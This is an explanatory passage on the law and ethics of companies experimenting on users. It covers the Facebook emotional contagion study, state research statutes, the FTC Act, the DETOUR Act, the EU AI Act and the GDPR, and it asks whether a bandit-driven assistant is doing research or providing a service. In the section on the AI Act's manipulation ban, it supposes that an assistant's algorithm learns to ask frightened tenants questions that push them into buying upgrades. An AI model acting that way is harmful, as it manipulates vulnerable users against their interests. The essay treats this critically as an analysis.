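The best-known dispute over these rules concerns an experiment that changed what people saw on Facebook. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people pick up emotions from friends' posts without seeing those friends in person. Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was a professor at Cornell, and Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time of the experiment.

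For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its automatically selected stream of friends' posts, for 689,003 randomly chosen people who used the site in English. One experiment reduced positive posts, and a parallel one reduced negative posts. Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list, so no researcher read the text. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the person's user ID, of being left out of that viewing. Control groups lost a similar share of posts regardless of emotional content. The missing posts remained on the friends' own pages, and direct messages were unaffected.

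The team then counted the emotional words in what these people wrote themselves, which came to more than 3 million posts and 122 million words. Compared with the control groups, the changes were as follows:

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 10 fewer per 10,000 | 4 more per 10,000 |
| Negative | 6 more per 10,000 | 7 fewer per 10,000 |

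These effects were tiny. The largest was 0.02 standard deviations, far too small to notice in a single person. People also wrote 3.3% less when Facebook removed positive posts and 0.3% less when it removed negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale, and estimated that even the weakest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They concluded that friends' emotions influence our moods, but they measured the words people wrote and did not ask anyone how they felt.

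Apart from the question of purpose, the experiment easily fits the definitions. Facebook manipulated people's environment, recorded how they responded and analysed the results. The purpose is less clear, because the paper presents the experiment both as one of the tests Facebook continually runs to make the feed more engaging and as an answer to a scientific dispute that earlier, correlational studies had left open. If the second aim was part of the plan in 2012, it clearly counts as seeking generalizable knowledge.

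The rule still did not bind Facebook because, as Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explained, the company was private, received no federal research funding, and was not seeking approval for a drug or medical device. It was harder to determine whether Cornell should have reviewed its researchers' part in the study.

In a statement that Grimmelmann reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study’s Authorship and Review* (2014), Cornell said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, not the data. Cornell's IRB therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that it did not need to review the project. Cornell described the two researchers' work as initial discussions, analysis of the results and help with the paper. However, the paper credits all three authors with designing the research.

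But Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), said the authors had told her that their university's IRB had approved the study, treating the material as a "pre-existing dataset". An IRB that decides no review is necessary has not approved the study. And if the Cornell researchers helped design the experiment, the dataset did not exist when they began.

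Cornell was probably right that OHRP's policy did not require a review. Michelle Meyer, a professor who wrote about the case, agreed, VentureBeat reported. HHS's guidance supports that view if Hancock and Guillory received only results. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* quotes Grimmelmann's account of a complaint that he and a colleague made to the federal research ethics office about Cornell's handling of the case. He objected that university researchers should not be able to escape their obligations by passing the work through a private company. Both positions can be correct, because the law may allow an arrangement that it should prohibit.

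The journal's policy required authors to follow the Common Rule. In July 2014 it published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook had been "under no obligation to conform" to the rule and that the rule did not prevent the authors from using the data. He stood by the decision to publish the study, but he was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

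The first of the three main arguments made by Facebook's defenders was that users had consented. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock wrote that everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy before opening an account, and that this was informed consent. Facebook made a similar argument from its terms of use, according to The Cornell Daily Sun (2014). This argument fails by the Common Rule's standard, because a general policy accepted at sign-up does not tell people that they are in a study, what it is for, how long it will last or how to leave it.

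Fiske also reported the argument that the experiment resembled ordinary use because Facebook always filters everyone's feed. This is a better argument, but it concerns how much risk the experiment added and doesn't show that anyone agreed to take part.

Kramer added that the change had been minimal, affecting a small percentage of content for a short period. The effects on what people wrote were small, but the change to some users' feeds was large. About 46.8% of posts contained a positive word, so a user with a 10% chance of losing each of those posts would miss under 5% of the feed on a given viewing, while a user with a 90% chance would miss about 42%.

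### What federal law leaves uncovered

If the company behind the four-move assistant pays for the experiment itself, the Common Rule does not require it to consult an IRB, ask users for consent, keep the risk minimal or tell anyone afterwards. Some state laws, however, extend the federal standards to private research.

The gap is unrelated to how risky an experiment is. A privately funded experiment that asks distressed people intimate questions at random needs neither an IRB's approval nor a valid exemption, while a federally funded study of whether tenants prefer formal letters needs one or the other. The Congressional Research Service has raised the related issue for Congress of whether the rule adequately protects people when researchers reuse their identifiable private information to develop AI.

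The Facebook case also shows that a company can reduce outside scrutiny by working alone and keeping its results private. Questions about review arose there because academics had joined the project and a journal had published it. Meslin, an expert interviewed by Relias Media, feared that attacking Facebook "could drive research underground and make it more secretive".

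## Which other laws require consent or limit such experiments?

The Common Rule usually doesn't apply to an experiment that a company pays for itself, but Maryland applies the same standards to private research. Other laws may apply because of what the company tells its users, how risky its product is or what data it handles. Some of these laws cover the four-move assistant and others don't, sometimes because of a single phrase.

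### Maryland

*Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002* (FindLaw) requires anyone conducting human-subject research to follow the federal regulations. This applies to "all research using a human subject", including research the federal regulations would not otherwise cover. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) wrote to the director of OHRP that the federal requirements would apply to all research conducted in the state from 1 October that year, "regardless of funding source".

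The company therefore loses its best defence, that no federal money is involved. It can still argue that it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge, because FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001* defines "research" and "human subject" as the federal regulations do.

If that argument fails, the company needs an IRB's approval and either the users' consent or a waiver. The Maryland Attorney General concluded in a separate analysis of the bill that the federal exemptions still apply. The company could therefore announce the experiment, get users' agreement and try to qualify for the exemption for benign behavioural interventions. The 2002 law also requires IRBs to show their redacted minutes to anyone who asks, so a journalist could find out how a board had voted on the experiment. Because Maryland adopts "any subsequent revision" of the federal rules, any change HHS makes to them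 will also change Maryland's law.

It is less clear when an online experiment counts as taking place in Maryland. A company with engineers in California could argue that it conducts its research there, and a tenant in Baltimore could reply that the question arrived in Baltimore. If the assistant's million daily conversations were spread evenly across the US population, about 18,000 would come from Maryland, which has slightly under 2% of that population. Nearly 700 of those conversations would get one of the three lesser moves.

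James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, both then law professors at the University of Maryland, relied on this statute in a 2014 letter to the state's Attorney General, Doug Gansler. The University of Maryland's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?* summarises their complaint, which concerned Facebook's emotional contagion study and experiments by the dating site OkCupid. OkCupid removed users' photos for a day to see how people would react, and its chief executive described the practice in a post titled "We Experiment on Human Beings!" MediaPost quotes Grimmelmann as saying that the companies' conduct "wasn't just unethical. It was illegal." Both companies denied wrongdoing.

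Techdirt objected that this reading could make any internet company's research on its users illegal without a review board's approval. The objection has some merit, because companies run such tests constantly. But the federal definition of research limits what the statute covers, and Facebook's study fits that definition much better than a routine test of two button colours does.

According to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, Gansler said his office would review the allegations but stressed that it had only a letter from a professor so far. The outcome of the review is unclear, so the episode is little evidence of how a court would read the statute.

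The Attorney General's powers are also limited. In the 2005 text that Justia's *Maryland Health* reproduces, the office may seek "injunctive or other relief" to prevent unlawful research, but it may not duplicate a federal agency's enforcement or sue if a federal agency has determined that an investigation is not warranted. An injunction would have been of little use against Facebook's experiment, which had ended more than two years before the complaint, but would be more useful against a bandit algorithm with no end date.

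### New York

New York's definitions do not depend on generalizable knowledge. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2441* defines a human subject as someone who may be exposed to physical, psychological or social injury by "research, development, or related activity". The activity must also depart from accepted methods of meeting the person's needs, or increase the ordinary risks of daily life. Because the definition includes development, the company could not avoid it by calling the experiment product development. A tenant might qualify as a subject if the question about sleep could distress them, but almost certainly not if asked only whether the letter should be formal.

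The same section counts a study as "human research" only if it involves a "physical or psychological intervention by the researcher upon the body". A question on a screen does not seem to act upon anyone's body, so the four-move experiment probably falls outside the statute. The phrase could instead mean any intervention on a person, since few psychological interventions act upon the body. But the statement of purpose in Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2440* favours the narrower reading, because it begins with medical research and speaks of a right against research upon one's body without consent. An assistant that tried out unproven forms of therapy on its users would be a closer case.

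Where the statute does apply, it is stricter than the Common Rule. Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2442* requires voluntary, informed, written consent from the subject, or from a parent if the subject is a minor, even when the risk is low. *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2444* also requires the institution to set up a review committee of at least five people approved by the state's commissioner. *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2445* exempts research that is subject to federal rules and complies with them. So New York's rules mainly cover research that federal rules don't, which includes most private experiments.

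### The FTC Act and the DETOUR Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not they count as research. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often relies on Section 5 in privacy cases, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute.

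Neither test requires consent to an experiment. The company would have a legal problem if it had told users that it never experiments on their conversations, or that the assistant always gives the response it rates best, because the 5% rule would make both statements false. If the company said nothing, the FTC would have to show that the silence misled users and that the truth would have mattered to them. That seems easier to show for the sleep question than for the formality question.

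Unfairness would be harder to establish. Most of the failures caused by exploration are small disappointments, such as a letter the tenant rejects, and the results may improve the assistant for everyone. The claim would be much stronger against an assistant that asked distressed people intimate questions at random.

Congress has considered requiring consent directly. Senators Warner and Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences to Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in April 2019. It would have applied to online operators with more than 100 million authenticated users (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2019). Under the bill's text, these operators could not "subdivide or segment consumers of online services into groups" for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent (U.S. Congress).

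The bill, in its various versions, went well beyond consent:

- The operator had to set up an independent review board to approve experiments and review them periodically.
- At least every three months, it had to tell users and the public about any experiments meant to promote engagement or sales, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.
- If it found that it had obtained someone's consent improperly, a text from the U.S. Senate gave it two business days to get proper consent. Otherwise it had to remove that person's data, or stop the experiment if it could not.

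The American Action Forum criticised the bill as a massive extension of the FTC's authority. That description is fair for a large assistant, because the bill required consent even for experiments that neither harmed nor misled anyone.

The bill's wording about groups suits an A/B test better than a bandit. The four-move policy draws a new move in each conversation, so no tenant belongs to a fixed group, and a company could have argued that it wasn't dividing its users. The company would probably have lost, since comparing the moves means grouping the people who received each one, but the bill could have avoided the dispute by referring to random variation.

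The DETOUR Act never became law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists a July 2023 version of the bill as defunct (*DETOUR Act*, 2023), and there seems to be no later version.

### Consent to real-world testing under the EU's AI Act

The European Union requires informed consent for some commercial AI tests. Its AI Act covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's current wording, including the changes of July 2026.

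Article 60 lets a company test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market. High-risk systems include those for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and grading students. The European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the Act in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which extended Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

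Article 61 requires the subjects' freely given consent before the test starts. The company must first explain, concisely and clearly:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause;
- the conditions of the test and how long the subject's part will last;
- the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time, without giving a reason or suffering any detriment;
- how to ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded;
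- the test's EU-wide identification number and a contact for further information.

The company must date and document the consent and give the subject a copy. Anyone who withdraws may also demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Unlike the Common Rule, the Act has no general waiver for low-risk tests. It waives consent only for law enforcement, when seeking consent would make the test impossible. Even then, the test must have no negative effect on the subjects, and the company must delete their data afterwards.

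As well as obtaining consent, the company must submit a plan to a national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months, with a possible extension of six more, so an exploration policy that ran indefinitely would not qualify.

The four-move assistant doesn't need consent under these articles, because helping a tenant with a letter is not a high-risk use. Its question about sleep doesn't make it high-risk, because the Act counts a system as emotion recognition only if it uses biometric data, which excludes a typed answer about sleep. A voice assistant that inferred stress from the tenant's voice might qualify.

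The assistant is also already on the market, and Article 60 covers only tests before that point. A company that tests a high-risk system before launch, such as one that grades students, must get the students' consent. After launch, it could vary the system's behaviour for far more students, and Articles 60 and 61 would no longer apply. The Act's other rules for high-risk systems would apply, but they do not similarly require consent to each experiment.

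The gap is wider for now because the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 60 still became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions for providers*.

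### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 applies to every AI system on the EU market, whatever its risk category, and the ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". For the ban to apply, the technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

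A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. A tenant facing eviction could well be in such a situation.

Choosing a question at random is not manipulative in itself, and a question about sleep is unlikely to cause significant harm. But the algorithm might learn to ask harmful questions. Suppose it is rewarded when a user buys a paid upgrade, and it learns that frightened tenants buy more after a question about losing their home. If some of them spend their rent money on the upgrade, the company may have broken the law even if nobody there planned it, because the effect on behaviour can be enough. The company could reply that no one used the technique "purposefully". That reply would be weaker under the second ban, which does not contain the word.

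Neither ban makes an exception for users who consented to take part, and under Article 60, real-world tests remain subject to Article 5.

### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, governs how the company handles information about identifiable people. It has no separate rule on randomised treatment. It nearly always applies to the four-move assistant's users in the EU, because the company records what they type and how they react.

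The company needs one of six legal bases to use the data. One is consent, but the company may instead rely on its legitimate interests if it needs the data to pursue them and the user's interests do not outweigh them. It could plausibly use this basis to compare answering immediately with first asking about formality. It would still have to tell users what it uses their data for, and they could object to that use.

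The question about sleep may require consent that the other three moves do not, because an answer such as "I've had insomnia since the dispute began" is information about health, which the GDPR protects more strictly. To use it, the company would need the tenant's explicit consent or another specific exception, and legitimate interests alone would not be enough. Even if the tenant consented to the use of the data, that wouldn't necessarily include agreeing to be part of an experiment.

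If the project counts as scientific research, the GDPR makes it easier to reuse data, with safeguards, but the company still needs a legal basis. The GDPR defines profiling as automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. A policy that uses a tenant's history to predict which question will work is probably profiling, but one that picks questions at fixed odds is not. The GDPR's special restrictions on fully automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which the choice of a question would rarely have.

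These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making legitimate interest an explicit legal basis for developing or operating AI systems, subject to safeguards (law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025). That would strengthen the company's position on most of its data. The Commission also proposed changing the rules on scientific research and automated decisions, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped those changes.

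On 21 October 2026, the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on these changes to the GDPR. It still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The changes are separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July.

| Law | What triggers it | What it requires | Does it cover the four-move assistant? |
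|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland statute | Research on human subjects, as federally defined | IRB approval, and consent or a waiver, unless exempt | Yes, if the aim is generalizable knowledge |
| New York statute | Risky intervention "upon the body" | Written consent and committee review | Probably not |
| FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practices | No deception or unjustified substantial injury | Yes, but silence alone may not break it |
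| DETOUR Act | Behavioural experiments by very large operators | Consent, review and disclosure | No, it never became law |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Testing a high-risk system before launch | Consent and an approved plan | No |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | A complete ban | Only if it learns harmful moves |
| GDPR | Use of personal data | A legal basis and notice | Yes, with stricter rules for answers about health |

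## Is an assistant that varies its questions doing research or providing a service?

Under Maryland's statute, the research rules cover the four-move experiment if the company hopes to learn something about people in general, but not if it only wants a better product, even though the tenant gets the same question about sleep in both cases. The word "research" matters this much because of a boundary that the Belmont commissioners drew in the opening part of their report, mainly with doctors in mind.

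### Belmont's boundary

The commissioners used "practice" to mean interventions "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" that have a reasonable expectation of success. They used "research" to mean an activity that tests a hypothesis and permits conclusions, and so contributes to generalizable knowledge, such as theories or statements of relationships. Investigators usually set out the objective and procedures of the research in a formal protocol.

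The Belmont Report says that a doctor who departs from standard treatment isn't doing research merely because the treatment is new, although radically new procedures should go through formal research at an early stage. Practice doesn't become research because it benefits other people either. Vaccination, for example, is still practice even though it also protects the patient's neighbours. But when one activity combines research and practice, "any element of research" is enough to require review.

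The report's third footnote limits its scope. The commissioners declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because they thought its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research, and they left the matter to a successor body. They didn't define the term, which in the 1970s commonly meant trials of public policy, such as the experiments that guaranteed some American families a minimum income.

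A company might claim that its A/B tests belong under this footnote, since they too change a service for a large population to see what happens. The claim looks weak for the four-move assistant, because asking one person a question and recording the reaction is an ordinary method of behavioural research, which the commissioners did cover. They also left social experimentation undecided, so the footnote would not give the company permission even if it applied.

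### Why exploration fits neither side

Doctors routinely ask questions in order to learn, and this is not considered research. According to *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012), the commissioners invented the phrase "generalizable knowledge" to separate research findings from what a doctor learns about one patient through diagnosis and treatment. An assistant that asks about the tone of the letter because it needs the answer is likewise providing a service.

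With an exploration policy, the company can also learn whether asking works. The tenant's answer helps with the tenant's letter, while the random draw that led to the question helps the company compare questions.

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) explains that a learning algorithm passes over the action that currently looks best only for the sake of future users. It treats the present user's loss as an externality, or side effect, that future users impose. An action chosen for the sake of future users can't be "solely" for the tenant's benefit, even if it turns out well for the tenant.

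The tenant may be one of those future users, but someone who returns next week gets only a small share of an improvement that thousands of conversations contributed to. It would be different if the assistant tried several approaches with one tenant to find out what suits that tenant. That would be much like a doctor trying two blood-pressure drugs in turn on the same patient, which is practice rather than research.

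If the assistant is rewarded for selling a paid upgrade, the company learns from the question about sleep what sells. The present user then gives something up, and even future users may gain nothing from it.

Exploration isn't clearly research either. Thompson sampling can shift the odds between moves without anyone stating a hypothesis or drawing a conclusion, and an engineer may never look at the running counts it uses. But the software collects those counts systematically, and they record how people respond to different questions. That seems enough to count as an element of research, if knowledge about one product's users can count as generalizable.

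Raghavan and colleagues also studied an alternative, the greedy algorithm, which always takes the action that currently looks best. It performs badly in the worst case, but they proved that it nearly matches the best possible algorithm when users' circumstances vary enough, because the variety supplies data that deliberate exploration would otherwise have to produce. The proof assumes a linear relation between circumstances and rewards, so it doesn't show that a chat assistant could manage without exploring. A greedy assistant is still a useful comparison because it learns from every user while giving each one its current best guess, which is much closer to what the commissioners meant by practice.

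### Five cases

Suppose the company could run its million daily conversations in any of these ways:

- **Random wording.** The assistant always answers at once. Chance affects only its choice of words, and nobody compares the outcomes.
- **Launch.** From Monday, the assistant asks every user a personal question before it helps.
- **A/B test.** For two weeks, 10% of users get the personal question, and the company compares them with another 10% who get an immediate answer.
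- **Bandit.** The four-move policy runs as before, with its 5% of exploration.
- **Published bandit.** The same policy runs, and the company publishes what it learns about how people respond to questions.

People have proposed several tests for telling research from service. They give different answers:

| Case | Aims at knowledge beyond the product? | Randomised comparison? | Uses moves the company rates lower? | Published? | Personal questions a day |
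|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wording | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Launch | No | No | No | No | 1,000,000 |
| A/B test | Usually not | Yes | Only once one version is ahead | No | 100,000 |
| Bandit | Usually not | Yes | Yes | No | 12,500 |
| Published bandit | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12,500 |

Intent to publish is an easy test for research, but official guidance doesn't treat it as decisive. Gardner, a psychologist writing for the blog The Incidental Economist, imagines a clinic that phones a random half of its patients to ask about a drug's side effects. He says the clinic needs no consent if it only uses the results itself, but that the project becomes research if the clinic wants to publish them. He considers this arbitrary, and it would be if the rules worked that way. But HHS has advised that a plan to publish doesn't necessarily make a quality improvement project research,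 and that a project may be research even if nobody intends to publish. University of Pennsylvania's *Quality / Performance Improvement FAQs* quotes HHS as calling the intent to publish "an insufficient criterion". NIH's *QA QI vs. Research* (2026) gives the same advice, as long as the publication makes clear that it reports quality improvement.

The law looks to the company's aim instead, but that line is also hard to justify. Covering only the published bandit looks like the most arbitrary of the verdicts, because the tenant gets the same question at the same odds in the private one. The only difference for the tenant is any risk to privacy when the data come out. Such a rule also gives the company a reason not to publish, and then outsiders can't check the results or the ethics.

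*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a real system, similar to the published bandit, that used reinforcement learning to choose how social networks should respond to accounts that software had classified as abusive. The researchers gave three reasons for not asking users for consent. A consent screen would have taken a lot of engineering, people might have behaved differently if they knew about the study, and those who agreed might not have been typical. The researchers relied instead on the networks' agreement to the research. A network can't really consent on behalf of the people whose accounts it is restricting, but readers can dispute the researchers' argument because they published it. The researchers also point out that several recent studies of millions of users on Reddit, Facebook and Google Chrome didn't discuss consent.

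Randomisation distinguishes the A/B test from the launch, but this difference has little to do with what happens to users. At the success rates used earlier, users would have 200,000 fewer successes a day because of the launch and 2,500 fewer because of the bandit's personal questions. Yet only the bandit would look like research, a contrast that defenders of product testing often stress.

Linnet Taylor argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that releasing generative AI to the public is itself an unregulated experiment on society. She points to lawyers who filed AI-drafted briefs with invented citations. Her use of "experiment" is so broad that it covers nearly any new product, and a company that makes no comparisons may learn very little. But Taylor is right that a launch can do harm whether or not anyone designed it as a test.

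Some institutions look for further signs of research. University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* lists randomisation, a fixed protocol and a delay before anyone uses the results, among other features. An A/B test has all three, but a bandit has only randomisation, because its odds keep changing and it uses each result almost immediately. By this checklist, a bandit looks less like research, although it keeps using moves that it already rates lower. A system such as OLIVIA, which explores by adding a bonus instead of drawing at random, would lack even randomisation. The 2016 *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* used a broader test, systematic variation in users' experience, which covers both kinds of exploration as well as experiments that deliberately slow down a web page.

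Testing whether the company departs from the user's interest comes closest to identifying what is troubling about exploration, but the test also covers much that isn't research. A company that asks all its users a question that frightens tenants, because frightened tenants buy more upgrades, departs much further from their interests than a bandit algorithm that tries a question about formality.

Michelle Meyer argues in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers* (2018) that producing knowledge for the world at large may have nothing to do with why a customer deals with a company, and that the customer may bear a risk for other people's benefit. Work to improve the product is more likely to benefit the people it affects, provided that "improve" means better for customers and not just more profitable. She notes that customer benefit and profit are hard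 to separate. Time spent on Facebook sells advertising and is also a rough sign of enjoyment, but people can want something, such as a second dessert, while wishing they didn't. A tenant may likewise keep talking to an assistant late into the night and regret it in the morning.

The remaining candidate test is risk. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* reports that attempts to find criteria that reliably separate research from practice have been unsatisfactory, and proposes screening projects for risk instead. If personal questions distress people, this test rightly ranks the launch highest, and treats a question about formality as trivial in every design. But it can miss wrongs that do no harm. A tenant who asks why the assistant is asking about sleep, and gets a false answer, has grounds for complaint even if the conversation goes well.

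Risk and departure from the user's interest therefore matter most morally, but neither determines whether something is research. Applying the "any element of research" rule literally, and so reviewing everything except the random wording and the launch, would avoid the argument but would be difficult because there are so many experiments. Meyer reports that Google was running more than 10,000 a year by 2016, or about 27 a day.

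### Koko

In January 2023, Rob Morris, co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received emotional support with the help of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The model drafted replies, and human helpers could send, edit or discard them. Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages higher than those that people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. But he wrote that the approach stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

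Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that the feature was optional and that users had known about it. His reply is hard to reconcile with his first announcement, and it is still unclear how much each recipient knew when they read a message.

The tests also give mixed results for Koko. Helpers who sent a draft presumably hoped to comfort the recipient, which sounds like practice. Nothing in Morris's account suggests that Koko randomised anything. If helpers used the drafts when they liked them, the higher ratings may partly reflect which conversations they chose. Yet Morris publicly drew a general lesson about people, that simulated empathy feels empty. The risk was greater than in most product tests, because some recipients may have been in crisis.

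Koko would have looked more like research under the randomisation test if it had assigned the drafts at random. The recipients would probably have faced about the same danger, and the comparison would have been more useful.

### The same dispute in medicine

Doctors and ethicists have argued for half a century about the boundary between research and accepted practice. Beauchamp and Saghai trace the debate to Senate hearings in 1973, where the physician and ethicist Jay Katz warned that investigators were increasingly labelling studies as therapy to escape the guidelines. Congress then told the commission to consider where the boundary lay.

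Robert Levine, a consultant to the commission, wrote in 1975 that research and practice could not be described as mutually exclusive. By February 1976 the commissioners had decided that they could. Beauchamp and Saghai call the result a "segregation model", in which an activity may include both research and practice, but each part is logically one or the other. The model depends on the idea of generalizable knowledge, and they find no careful analysis of that idea in the commission's work, the regulations or the bioethics literature.

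The commissioners also never concluded that medical practice was safe. One staff member, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, suspected that Congress had wrongly assumed research was inherently riskier, and several people on the commission thought some untested treatments were more dangerous than well-designed studies. The commissioners left medical practice alone largely because it was outside their mandate and doctors would have fought them. Commissioner Robert Cooke said that a law touching on practice would never have passed Congress. So a company can't cite the Belmont Report as authority for the view that changing a service needs no ethical scrutiny.

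Beauchamp later joined the critics of the distinction. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), he, Faden, Kass and other colleagues argued for abandoning it in health care. In a learning health system, hospitals routinely gather knowledge from the care they give and use it to improve that care. The distinction hinders this, they wrote, because it encourages staff to redesign useful projects to avoid having them classified as research, even when this makes the projects less rigorous. Concerns about research oversight almost stopped the expansion of a programme that had saved thousands of lives by preventing bloodstream infections in intensive care. Few people demanded ethical oversight of the existing care, though about 30,000 Americans a year were dying unnecessarily of such infections.

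They would replace the boundary with seven obligations. Health professionals and institutions must respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgement, give each patient optimal care, avoid imposing non-clinical burdens, address unjust inequalities, and keep learning. Patients must contribute to that learning, which is the most controversial of the seven. This duty rests on what the group calls a norm of common purpose: everyone needs good, affordable health care, nobody can secure it alone, and each patient benefits from what doctors learned from earlier ones. The duty has limits, so a trial of a new device would still need express consent, whereas a study of how often to repeat a simple laboratory test might not.

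The obligation to give optimal care requires comparing the benefit patients can expect with the learning activity to the benefit they would probably have had without it. This comparison is more useful for judging the four-move assistant than labeling its activity research. On the first morning, nobody knows which move is best, so the tenant loses nothing that anyone could have predicted. After a day of results, the company knows that a personal question lowers the chance of success by about 20 percentage points, so it needs a stronger justification for each further personal question.

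Others think the critics went too far. Brody and Miller (2013), in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, support learning health systems and want to reduce unnecessary regulation, but they see no need to abandon the distinction between research and practice to do so. They compare some of the arguments against it to the conceptual errors that confused research ethics before the Belmont Report. They also say the critics overlooked how the relationship between physician and patient differs from the one between investigator and subject. Levine had already worried that subjects would mistake some research for treatment. A patient who believes her doctor chose a drug for her needs to know if it was assigned under a study protocol.

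*Learning health care systems* accepts that the boundary is too vague to show how much oversight an activity needs, but makes the more practical objection that renaming the whole grey zone doesn't provide much guidance either. *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* holds that those two activities are indistinguishable, and proposes committees for them separate from those for other clinical research.

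The two sides disagree less than they seem to. We can use the distinction between research and service to tell people what kind of relationship they are in, and still base the amount of oversight on risk and burden. For the four-move assistant, that would mean telling tenants that it asks some questions partly so the company can learn something, whether or not a lawyer would call that research.

### Where the medical comparison fails

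A doctor must seek the best outcome for each patient. A software company must honour its contracts, obey consumer law and avoid negligence, but these duties don't normally require it to choose the most helpful reply. Its ordinary service is also meant to make money, so it isn't "solely" for the user's benefit. Most of what the company does is therefore neither practice nor research in the commissioners' sense.

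This helps the company in one respect, because it usually breaks no professional duty when its assistant asks the tenant a less promising question, whereas a doctor may break one by giving a patient the treatment that looks worse in order to learn from it. A poor letter is also rarely as serious as a poor treatment.

In another respect, the comparison with health care badly weakens the company's case. Faden, Kass and colleagues could ask patients to accept some learning without specific consent because their framework included strong protections. Clinicians owe each patient optimal care, institutions must tell patients what they are studying, and the knowledge serves a health system that everybody needs. A company that keeps its results secret and uses them to sell upgrades can't appeal to a common purpose. The argument from reciprocity has some force, because users benefit from what the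 company learned from earlier users. But they didn't join a shared project, and many pay a subscription. Faden, Kass and colleagues held that paying for care doesn't fulfill a patient's duty to contribute, but it is hard to see why a paying software customer would have that duty at all.

The difference between research and service also depends on how the company presents its product. If the company advertises an assistant that acts in the user's interest, and people therefore tell it about their debts and insomnia, the company has encouraged something like the trust that patients place in doctors. It may not have a doctor's legal duties, but users have reason to feel misled if the assistant asked them a question partly for someone else's benefit.

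### When the system chooses the experiments

Both sides of the medical debate assume that a person decides what to study. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and Hanna Wallach looked at what happens when software decides, which they call autonomous experimentation. They noted that large experiments on users were nothing new, but that the particular risks of autonomous ones had received too little attention even though companies were already trying them on a massive scale. They considered the matter urgent because the techniques affected services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care. In their talk, they applied the Belmont principles to users, which meant protecting their autonomy, minimising their risk and distributing that risk fairly.

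Driving directions illustrate the problem. Raghavan and colleagues cite Bird's group for raising fairness concerns about driving directions. A navigation app can learn how long a back road takes only if somebody drives down it, so it may send a few drivers that way. Some will arrive late so that later drivers get better directions. No traffic engineer chooses those drivers or decides when to try the road.

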